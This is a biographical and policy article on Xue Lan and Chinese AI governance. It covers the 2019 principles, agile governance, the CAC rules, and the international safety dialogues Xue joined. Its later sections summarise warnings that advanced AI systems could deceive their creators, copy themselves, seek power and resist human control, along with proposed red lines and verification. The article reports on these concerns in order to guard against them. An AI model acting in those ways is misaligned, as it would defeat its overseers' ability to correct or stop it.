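# Xue Lan and the governance of artificial intelligence in China

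## Xue Lan's career and the place of expert advisers in Chinese AI policy

Xue Lan (薛澜, born 1959) is a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and an adviser to the Chinese government on artificial intelligence. Since 2019 he has chaired the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (the governance committee), which advises China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). He is also dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Foreign researchers and officials study his views because he holds these posts and also publishes in English and works with institutions abroad. His papers and talks show how someone close to Chinese policymaking thinks about AI, but it is harder to say how much they reveal about policy itself, which depends on what an adviser in China can do.

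### From engineering to public policy

Xue trained as an engineer at the Changchun Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, then took two master's degrees at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, one of them in public administration. Brookings, the Washington think tank where he is a nonresident senior fellow, lists both master's degrees. He completed a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. According to his official Tsinghua University biography, *薛 澜*, he was an assistant professor at George Washington University before returning to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua.

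From 2000 to 2018 Xue helped run Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, as associate dean, executive associate dean and, from 2008, dean. He also directs the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP), which the university founded in 2003 with support from MOST. So his working relationship with the ministry began long before his work on AI.

In September 2018 he became dean of Schwarzman College, which houses a one-year master's programme at Tsinghua for students from China, the United States and elsewhere. Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, modelled the programme on the Rhodes Scholarship and gave more than $100 million. In announcing Xue's appointment, Schwarzman Scholars (2018) reported that it had raised $578 million towards a $600 million endowment. That year's class had 135 students from 38 countries. The programme's stated purpose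 is to train future leaders who can link China with the rest of the world, and the job gives Xue regular contact with foreigners that few Chinese ministry officials would have.

He has kept these posts. *专访薛澜* (2026), an interview published in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 on 20 November 2026, after the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, introduces him as dean of both Schwarzman College and I-AIIG. He also sits on the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration and was a member of the first leadership panel of the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

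### Epidemics and innovation

Before AI, Xue mainly studied how countries build up their science and technology and how governments cope with emergencies. Tsinghua University's *XUE Lan* lists publications ranging from a 1997 article on the reform of China's innovation system to studies of wind turbines, industrial robots and carbon trading. His research on emergencies is more relevant to his later views on AI.

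Xue's work on crisis management took shape around SARS, the respiratory disease that infected more than 5,000 people in China and killed nearly 350 from late 2002. His book on the subject, written with Zhang Qiang and Zhong Kaibin, appeared in Chinese in May 2003, during the epidemic. In the English edition, *Crisis management in China*, Xue, Zhang and Zhong (2022) argue that crises have become a major challenge for Chinese governments because the country is in transition.

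In the late 1990s, Chinese scholars began discussing the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society", in which progress in science and technology itself produces new dangers. Lim, a sociologist at Singapore Management University, wrote in 2020 that policy elites therefore had their concepts ready when SARS created an opportunity for reform. An amendment to the constitution replaced "martial law" with the broader "state of emergency", and an emergency response law of 2007 adopted a risk-based approach. Lim describes a whole community of scholars and does not mention Xue. But Zhong, one of Xue's co-authors, took part in drafting both the 2007 law and the national contingency plan of 2005, according to the biographical notes in their book.

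Xue's next large study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Emergency Response in China* (Xue and Zeng 2019), examined how the reformed system responded to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, using interviews and questionnaires in Beijing, Fujian, Henan, Guangdong and Sichuan. The publisher calls it the first third-party evaluation of a public health event in China. This overstates the study's independence, because Zeng Guang worked at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, which was part of the system under evaluation.

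*Evaluations from Different Parties on Influenza A (H1N1) Prevention and Control* (2018), a chapter by Xue and Zeng, reports that nearly 92% of 3,262 randomly sampled residents were satisfied with the central government's performance, and 85% with their local government's. Interviewers collected these answers door to door, and people may not speak freely about the central government to a stranger. Fewer patients were satisfied (65%), and only 42% called the measures fair.

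The answers of medical staff at 29 hospitals are more informative because the survey asked about each phase of the epidemic separately. The share of staff who called the treatment measures timely fell from 93%, when the only cases were imported, to 85% at the peak. Over the same period, the share who called the measures rational rose from 84% to 91%. Xue and Zeng also found more complaints about strictness in Henan and concluded that policy should vary with regional conditions.

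This is close to the problem Xue later took up in AI, where regulators have to act before the facts are known. His answer, which he calls agile governance, is to make imperfect rules quickly and revise them later. The hospital figures are weak evidence for that idea, because the shifts are small and record opinions rather than outcomes. But the thinking is recognisably the same, and it appears in his other work from the time. In 2018 he published an article on an "adaptive governance approach" to the UN's development goals and had another accepted on "truncated decision-making and deliberative implementation" in Chinese policy.

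A second idea that carries over is that expert advice needs a fixed place in government. In *Public Health Emergency Command System of China*, Xue and Peng compared the command systems for SARS, H1N1 and COVID-19. They made proposals on coordination between agencies, emergency law, relations between central and local government, and the advisory board.

### The advisory committee of 2017

Xue's first AI post was on a 27-member strategic advisory committee set up to advise on "major deployments" in the development of AI. Wang Zhigang, who soon became minister, announced the committee on 15 November 2017 at a MOST meeting to launch work on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, that year's national strategy. Another member, Min Wanli, told a newspaper that month that the committee would give the government professional, strategic guidance, above all on building up China's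 AI industry.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, profiled the members and counted 17 academicians of the Chinese academies of science and engineering, including the chair, Pan Yunhe. Five others came from industry, three were researchers, and two, including Xue, were professors. As a specialist in public policy, Xue was thus an unusual member of a body whose job was to promote AI rather than restrain it.

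Little is known about what the committee did. Apart from the launch, CSET found Chinese media reports of only one event that the full committee attended, a work conference on 15 February 2019 hosted by the office that carries out the plan, which brings together 15 ministries and commissions. Members may well have given advice individually or in writing between the two events, but two reported gatherings give little reason to credit the committee, let alone Xue as a member, with any particular decision. Later in 2019, MOST set up the governance committee and made Xue its chair, which made him far more visible.

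### How advice travels

Committees are only one way for Chinese scholars to reach the government, and perhaps not the best one. Think tanks are another, and Xue both runs one and has published research on Chinese think tanks since 2007.

Commissioned work is the most concrete way advisers contribute to policy. Tsinghua University (2024) lists among CISTP's projects the national medium- and long-term plans for science and for education, research for a revision of the Law on Science and Technology Progress, and a joint study with the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, on Chinese innovation policy. Scholars on such projects supply analysis, and sometimes text, before officials settle the final version.

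Expert advisers also write reports for leaders. Xue was chief scientist of Tsinghua's Center for Crisis Management Research, and according to a brochure from the center, premiers and vice premiers have endorsed its reports on China's emergency system. Such an endorsement means that a leader received a report and approved of it, but not necessarily that anything changed as a result. The claim also comes from the institution that wrote the reports.

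Xue lectured to the Politburo, the Communist Party body of about two dozen top officials, on 28 April 2003 and 15 July 2011, years before he held any post in AI. Very few academics receive such an invitation.

Xue has also held standing appointments with the State Council, China's cabinet. He has been a member of its expert group on emergency management and is one of its counsellors, a post still listed in a 2026 conference biography from the University of Hong Kong. Counsellors study policy questions, comment on drafts and send the government suggestions and criticism. The title gives Xue a recognised right to be heard but no power to issue or block rules.

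### Who writes the rules

A handful of agencies have the power to issue rules. The clearest guide to them for outsiders is Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Sheehan warns that the internal politics are hard to read from abroad and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

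The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator, has been the main author and enforcer of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It also runs the system under which companies register and test models before release. For most of its time regulating AI, its main concern was the political risk that AI would upset the state's control of what people read and see online. Over roughly the last two years, CAC and the bodies under it have also turned to other dangers, including cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. CAC also serves as the office of a party commission on cyberspace chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which places it close to the top leadership.

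The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, had little to do with AI policy until ChatGPT appeared and alarmed Chinese leaders about the gap with the United States. They then apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate the ministries' work on AI. No one has announced this role publicly, and Sheehan cannot say how well it works. But since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory on key AI regulations, and it leads "AI+", the national programme for spreading AI through the economy.

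The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them, such as industry standards and testing. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads on diplomacy, and its arms control department coordinates AI affairs within the ministry.

MOST, the ministry behind both of Xue's AI committees, used to have a more central role in AI policy. Sheehan thinks it was probably the lead author of the 2017 development plan, and it certainly led the work to carry out the plan. In the following years, its expert committees published principles for AI ethics and governance, and some of their language influenced later texts, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Early on, the ministry also led efforts to make ethics reviews compulsory for research in sensitive fields.

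A reorganisation in 2023 changed the role of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). The party revived a Central Science and Technology Commission under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, and housed the commission's office in MOST. According to Lingua Sinica's *Ministry of Science and Technology of China*, the ministry gave up several units, including a biotechnology centre and the administration of foreign experts, and officials said it would move from managing individual research projects to supervision and guidance. People in China have told Sheehan that MOST is now meant to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. It advises the leadership on where science is heading and still funds large national projects. Its role in domestic AI regulation has shrunk, and the industry ministry took the lead when the ethics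 reviews MOST had championed became a final regulation in 2025.

The Ministry of Science and Technology is now closer to the party leadership and further from the drafting of AI rules. An adviser attached to the ministry, such as Xue, may therefore have a better chance of shaping how leaders see the long-term course of AI than of changing a clause in a Cyberspace Administration of China regulation.

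According to Sheehan, the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold no real power within the Chinese system, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to deal with outsiders. CAC, which writes the rules, is the obvious example of the second group. It is an inward-looking party body with, as far as Sheehan knows, little practice in discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. Xue, with his American doctorate and his international college, belongs to the first group. Even so, in a note on the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, Sheehan names him among the people who play "quite significant roles in AI testing and policy". Sheehan is less sure that the association itself has any power beyond that of its member institutions.

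## The governance committee, the 2019 principles and agile governance

MOST set up the governance committee in early 2019. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives the month as February. *Translation* (New America, 2019), an English version of the principles with notes from the Washington think tank, gives it as March, citing Xue. According to Xue, the ministry wanted the committee to research policy recommendations on AI governance and identify areas for international cooperation.

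The committee had seven members, far fewer than the advisory committee of 2017. Besides Xue, four came from universities and research institutes: Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two worked for companies, Zhou Bowen for the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi for Megvii, which makes facial recognition software. Industry therefore took part in the drafting from the start. No member came from a consumer group or a regulator.

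In May the minister, Wang Zhigang, said the committee was drafting principles, and it published them on 17 June. Outsiders seem to have contributed, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had already released its own "Beijing AI Principles" on 28 May, and a Chinese industry alliance had followed three days later with a draft pledge on self-discipline. Zeng said at the time that some 40 countries and international organisations had issued guidelines.

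### The eight principles

The first principle, harmony and friendliness, makes the common well-being of humanity the goal of AI development and requires respect for human rights and the security of society. Fairness and justice means removing bias from data, algorithms and products. Inclusivity and sharing covers environmental protection, narrower gaps between regions, help for disadvantaged groups and competition free of data monopolies. Respect for privacy calls for limits on personal data at every stage from collection to use, and for a way to revoke consent. The seventh principle, open collaboration, supports an international framework with broad consensus, but also "full respect" for each country's own approach.

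The fifth principle is "secure/safe and controllable". The translators used a slash because the Chinese word 安全 covers both security from attackers and safety from accidents. The committee asked for AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and "gradually" to become ones that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. It also wanted systems that resist interference, and a national capacity to assess and manage AI safety. It set no deadline, test or threshold for any of this, so developers had no measurable standard to meet.

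The sixth principle, shared responsibility, applies to developers, users and "other interested parties". They should obey the law, tell people about possible risks and prevent illegal uses. The committee also called for an accountability mechanism to settle who is responsible for what, but it did not design one or say who should pay when a system causes harm.

Under the eighth principle, agile governance, those who govern AI should respect the way the technology develops, find and resolve risks promptly, and keep improving their methods over the whole life of a product. Its last sentence calls for continuing research on the potential risks of more advanced future AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. An official Chinese advisory body had put the dangers of future systems on its agenda more than three years before ChatGPT was released, though the sentence commits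 no one to anything beyond research and foresight.

The committee also wrote for foreign readers. Its own English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), says governance should be "adaptive and inclusive" and involve many stakeholders. Neither phrase is in the eighth principle of the Chinese original, which Sun Yat-sen University (2024) reprints. The English preamble also mentions the UN's sustainable development goals, whereas New America's translation has only "sustainable development".

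### Xue's case for the principles

At the release, Xue denied that lax regulation explained China's rapid progress in AI and pointed instead to the size of its economy, which gives people "fertile ground" for applying the technology. He told CGTN that China was still a developing country and needed improvement, which was why the government had paid so much attention to regulation and "wrote these principles". The text bears only the committee's name, so by crediting it to the government he blurred the line between expert advice and state policy. He told Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, that the problems he had in mind were data privacy, machine ethics, AI safety, and misuse such as deepfake videos. Zeng said that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term effects of their work, and that education would be needed to put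 the principles into practice.

A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xue claimed early success for the principles. He said that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on them and that the international community had recognised them (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). The article names no company, and an internal policy is weak evidence of changed behaviour. In the same interview, Xue said that companies should take less user data and protect the data they already held more strictly, which suggests that much had stayed the same.

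He put only part of the blame on companies. At a forum during the conference, he said rules on the ownership and use of data "are still to be improved", according to Minghe Hu and Yujie Xue in *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily on China's AI leadership ambitions*. China's legislature had just begun reviewing a draft data security law.

### The ethical norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021 the committee published a longer document, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, to set out the principles in more detail. It contains six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, which the committee grouped under management, research and development, supply, and use.

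In 2019 the committee treated controllability as a quality that engineers should improve in their systems. Its main addition in 2021 was to turn controllability into a set of rights for people: to make decisions with full autonomy, to accept or refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction or stop a system at any time. The English translations differ on the last of these. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) has a right to "terminate" a system's operation, while AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has a right to "suspend" it. Both make humans ultimately responsible. Neither makes clear which humans may stop a system, which matters because a customer can stop using a chatbot but cannot switch off the model behind it.

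Under other, more practical articles, suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI, offer a simple way to turn it off, and prepare emergency procedures and compensation plans. The text also applies to public bodies, since "management" includes making policy and law. The committee told managers to define the limits of their power and not to use it to infringe people's rights.

CSET's translators point out that the document contains nothing about enforcement or punishments. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, labels it as proposed and not yet enacted. The norms are advisory, though they took effect on publication and made the committee responsible for explaining them and guiding their implementation.

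The committee has been much less visible since. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) lists ten notable Chinese documents on AI governance up to April 2023. Two came from the committee, the later being the 2021 norms. In his 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, Sheehan gives the committee no role in current rule-making.

Yet the committee has not formally disappeared. Kaiser Kuo introduced Xue as its chair in *Agile Governance*, a podcast interview from June 2026, and the biography printed that summer with Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, gives him the same title. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists Zeng as a member from 2019, with no end date. These biographies are good evidence that the titles survive, but not that the committee still meets or advises. MOST's retreat from domestic AI regulation since 2023 would be enough to explain the committee's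 silence.

### Agile governance in Xue's account

Xue gave his clearest short explanation of agile governance on 30 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders asked him at a panel in Washington how China regulates the risks of AI. I-AIIG printed the exchange in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Xue said agile governance has three parts.

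One part of agile governance is to value speed over completeness. Regulators normally review all the evidence, consult experts and companies, and try to leave no gaps, but Xue told Kuo that by the time they finish, the technology has changed. Regulators should therefore act quickly, accept some gaps and update the rules later. Another part is for government and companies to stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on risks together. Finally, regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except when there is clear danger to the public interest.

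Frequent revision confuses the companies that have to comply, as Sheehan noted in 2023, though Chinese regulators accept this as a drawback of regulating a fast-moving technology. Cooperation works only if officials know enough to judge what companies tell them. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, the officials reportedly showed so little technical understanding that the companies resorted to metaphors to explain them.

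Restraint in punishment, Xue's third part, fits the Chinese record least well. From 2020 to 2022 the state cracked down on its technology companies, and Xi Jinping himself decided to cancel the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised the government. Companies that remember this have reason to cooperate even when an AI rule carries mild penalties. The third part is better read as advice to regulators than as a description of how they have behaved.

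The term's meaning has also changed. Under the article on agile governance in the 2021 norms, managers should not "rush for quick success" when making decisions and building institutions. This emphasis is almost the opposite of accepting holes in order to move fast. The two can be reconciled, since a quick provisional rule may be less rash than a quick permanent one, but an official who endorses "agile governance" is not necessarily endorsing Xue's version of it.

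### Layers of rules

Xue calls the other half of the Chinese approach adaptive governance, or "learning by doing". He told Sanders that China built its system in stages rather than trying to complete it all at once. It began with the governance principles, then passed basic laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, and then wrote targeted regulations as new technologies appeared. Companies added voluntary safety commitments, which they updated in 2025.

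The actual history is less orderly. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the principles. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law that year, and Chinese scholars expected the law to unite the existing rules. China still has no such law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, although a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI. The approach Xue presents as a method is therefore partly the result of an unfinished plan for a comprehensive law.

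China has continued to issue narrow, targeted regulations. In April 2026 CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI services that imitate people and offer sustained emotional interaction. According to an analysis from the University of Cologne, these are the first national rules anywhere devoted to such services, and they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

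Xue chose the chatbot rules as his example for Sanders, and they show the approach at its fastest. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CAC completed a regulation on "deep synthesis", meaning images, audio, video and text that algorithms generate or alter. The regulation technically covered most generative AI, but CAC had written it with deepfakes in mind. A visible label helps with a fake video but much less with text from a general-purpose chatbot. The regulation also applied only to services provided over the internet.

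CAC published a new draft on 11 April 2023. It would require providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and the content their systems generated to be "true and accurate". Sheehan thought the data requirement might be impossible to meet for models trained on text from millions of websites, and no developer knew how to stop a language model from generating false statements. The draft prompted an unusually open debate among Chinese scholars, companies and officials about how to control content without stifling a young industry.

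The final text followed in July, three months after the draft, compared with ten months for the deep synthesis rules. It requires providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of training data and output, whereas the draft had required both to be accurate. It also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Sheehan called the result "significantly less restrictive". The final text kept the political requirements that content reflect "Core Socialist Values" and that providers of services that could sway public opinion file their algorithms with CAC.

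This partly fits Xue's description. CAC moved fast, listened to companies and gave way on demands they could not meet. But the draft's flaw was that it demanded too much, not that it left gaps, and CAC corrected it before the rules took effect, as regulators in many countries do after a consultation. The softer text also has a simpler explanation. According to Sheehan's 2026 guide, alarm over ChatGPT led the leadership to reconsider the balance between control and growth after its crackdown on technology companies.

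Xue's role in the measures is unknown. CAC wrote them, and it often draws on scholars from think tanks linked to other ministries when drafting such rules. Sheehan named Xue and his Tsinghua colleague Liang Zheng among the notable scholars in China's debates on AI governance, and singled out I-AIIG's reports on algorithm governance abroad. He did not trace any change in the measures to them.

### How far the principles reached

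The best evidence that the committee influenced policy, and support for Sheehan's view of that influence, is the wording of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which the foreign ministry published in October 2023. Like the principles, the Initiative opens with the goal of human well-being, on condition that society is kept secure and people's rights are respected. It calls on governments to "implement agile governance" and on developers to build trustworthy systems that people can review, monitor and trace, which is very close to the fifth principle. Its demand that AI always remain under human control matches the 2021 norms. The Chinese text also repeats a clause of the eighth principle, on keeping AI on a course that benefits humanity, adding only four characters, so that AI now has to benefit "the progress of human civilisation".

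Xi had already used some of this language in a 2018 speech, when he said that China must ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable. The committee repeated those three adjectives in its preamble a year later, so the foreign ministry could have taken them from either source. "Agile governance" is a better sign of the committee's influence, and the idea has spread beyond MOST. China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026) is an interview with Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry, who also thinks the greatest challenge is how slowly governance catches up with technology. The Initiative left out the committee's most distinctive sentence, the call for research on the risks of more advanced AI.

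Critics of non-binding principles can fairly object that shared wording changes little, because a company can ignore it without penalty. One test is the right to turn off recommendation algorithms, which resembles the right to withdraw in the 2021 norms and which CAC made binding at the end of that year. But CAC had published its draft regulation a month before the norms appeared, and Sheehan traces the regulation to the party's anger in 2017 at news apps whose algorithms chose what people read. This binding rule came from the party's concern about information, and the committee was at most working in parallel.

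Ethics review is a more promising case for the committee, since MOST promoted both the principles and the reviews. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* describes draft rules under which approved AI projects would be reviewed again at least once a year, or every six months if they had needed a second opinion from experts. China released a final trial version in April 2026. The rules set dates and duties for an ethics committee, which the principles never did, but they are linked to Xue's committee only by shared aims and the same parent ministry.

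One answer to the critics is Xue's account of learning by doing, in which principles come early, when nobody knows enough to write good law, and binding rules follow. This is a reasonable defence of the 2019 text, but it weakens with each year that a principle has no rule to enforce it. Xue seems to accept this. He told Sanders that the Chinese system "still has weaknesses and problems", and in a speech at Tsinghua in 2026 he argued that values such as fairness and transparency are slogans unless institutions turn them into "measurable and enforceable technical requirements".

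## International dialogues on AI safety, 2020 to 2025

As the governance committee became less visible, Xue gained another platform at Tsinghua, I-AIIG. The institute, founded in about 2020, studies how countries govern AI and how they could do so together. It has recommended policies for China and analysed those of other governments, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The institute publishes annual reports, research reports, books and papers.

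Four computer scientists convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and Xue was working with three of them at his own institute, I-AIIG. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, chairs the institute's academic committee. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* also lists Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The fourth convenor was Yoshua Bengio of Canada.

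I-AIIG also runs the yearly International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. Its conferences have included discussions of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In July 2026 it took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where it held a side event with the Simon Institute. I-AIIG (2026) reported that nearly 200 people attended the side event.

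I-AIIG's part in unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese is less clear. Another Tsinghua centre, led by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs the long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. I-AIIG's clearest contribution is co-hosting a workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 on early warning and crisis coordination. The other hosts included Carnegie, two Oxford groups and Fu's centre, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that was also a co-host. Participants came from several continents and met under the Chatham House rule, which forbids them to reveal who said what.

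### The turn to extreme risks

The governance committee's papers mainly covered issues such as fairness, privacy and accountability, although its 2021 norms called for human control of AI. In 2024 Xue put his name to four texts on AI safety in seven months: an IDAIS statement in March, an article in *Science* in May, a report on public goods in July and another IDAIS statement in September. He had not signed the first IDAIS statement, in October 2023. He therefore seems to have begun addressing extreme risks publicly in early 2024, though he may have been concerned about them earlier.

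The *Science* article, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", has 25 authors, including Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) introduced a full Chinese translation a week after publication. The article begins with companies' shift towards building general systems that act on their own and pursue goals. It warns of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. A capable system with the wrong goals could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself to other computers.

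"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 *Science* paper that Xue co-wrote, calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also recommends that companies commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model has specific dangerous abilities, and that they bear the burden of showing that their plans keep risks acceptable. It calls for governments to have expert institutions that can act quickly, and to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy, and halt work on them.

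This goes much further than the governance committee's papers, which gave nobody the power to stop a developer. The passage also calls for "adaptive" governance. Xue had used that word in his own work since at least 2018, but it is too common to show that he wrote the passage.

### How IDAIS works

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Scientists and governance experts spend a day or more discussing risks and agreeing a statement. At several meetings, they then presented the statement to officials or company executives. Xue attended as a governance expert.

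| Meeting | Date | Main demand | Xue's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance | No |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Yes |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety, verification | Yes |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safeguards against deception and loss of control | Yes |
| London | April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled attacks | Unconfirmed |

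IDAIS lists Xue as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements, and Concordia AI lists him as a signatory of the Shanghai statement. Singer and colleagues counted him as signing two of three statements, which was correct in June 2025, a month before the Shanghai meeting. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four conveners from a longer list of London signatories, so Xue's absence from the text is weak evidence that he did not sign.

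In Beijing the signatories proposed banning the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also proposed banning systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. According to the organisers, Chinese officials responded enthusiastically.

The Venice statement is the most detailed account of how to enforce such red lines. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) prints its recommendations in full. States would first create an international body to bring together their AI safety authorities. This body would ensure that each state adopts a minimum set of measures: registration of models, disclosure, and "tripwires" that signal danger. Later it could set standards for checking compliance, and states could make market access depend on meeting those standards.

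Within each country, developers would have to show the authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. The signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, set at levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to crossing one. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the chance of harm is low. A state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Outside auditors would need access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Monitoring would continue after release, because models that interact with users and with one another may behave in ways that were not predicted during testing.

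The signatories also wanted independent funds for research on safety and verification, and wanted this funding to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. Verification methods would let one state check another's claims without seeing its secrets, for example through audits, software logs or mechanisms built into AI chips. Many of these methods did not yet exist, and without them a state would have to trust its rivals' claims that they were complying.

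Xue makes an exception to agile governance when there is clear danger to the public. The Venice thresholds help define that exception, since they apply the heavy requirements only to models close to a red line.

At the Shanghai meeting, the signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

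The London participants warned that within a year AI would give groups or individuals with minimal capacity some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed, with biological misuse "not far behind". Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages. The participants called on governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and to put them in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Delaying their release would directly affect China, whose companies make many of the leading open-weight models.

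Zhang, one of the conveners, claimed after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, quotes the claim but gives no example.

### AI safety as a global public good

In July 2024, several Chinese institutions published a report describing AI safety as a global public good. Singer and colleagues name Xue as its lead drafter, which connects him more closely to the report than to a statement he signed with dozens of others.

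In economics, a good is public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. A published method for detecting deception in an AI model fits this definition, since a laboratory in Shanghai can use it without taking it away from one in San Francisco. An avoided catastrophe also fits, since it benefits people everywhere, whether or not their governments helped pay to prevent it.

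States and companies left to themselves supply too few global public goods. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and brings each of ten countries a benefit of 3. The project is worth 30 to the world but only 3 to a country that pays for it alone, so every country has reason to wait for another to pay. Companies face the same problem and also worry that a rival will get ahead while they spend time on safety. The remedy is for states to share the cost and hold one another to paying their part. Two months later, the Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good and proposed an international body and research funds on this basis.

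The argument does not apply to everything called safety. A company that stops its chatbot from giving customers bad advice gets much of the benefit itself, so it has reason to pay for that work. Protection against a runaway system may depend on the least careful developer. If so, more spending by the leading countries would not make up for a country that does nothing, which is a reason for common minimum standards and for help to countries with less expertise.

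Chinese officials also use the phrase "public good" in another sense. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that AI itself should be an international public good, while discussing support for developing countries. Li meant wider access to the technology, whereas the argument for safety as a public good is about funding protection from it. A government can endorse wider access without accepting any limit on its own developers.

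### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park that China also attended. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. In July, the Communist Party's leadership made an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" one of its goals for the next five years. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some already claimed the title on their websites, but months passed without an official decision.

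The outcome was CnAISDA, a network that did not require the government to choose among institutions. It made its first public appearance in February 2025, when I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute held a side event at the Paris AI summit. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Xue, Yao and Zeng Yi among CnAISDA's leaders, though it dates the founding to June 2025. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

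CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. The British institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The word "safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name and after it in the Chinese name.

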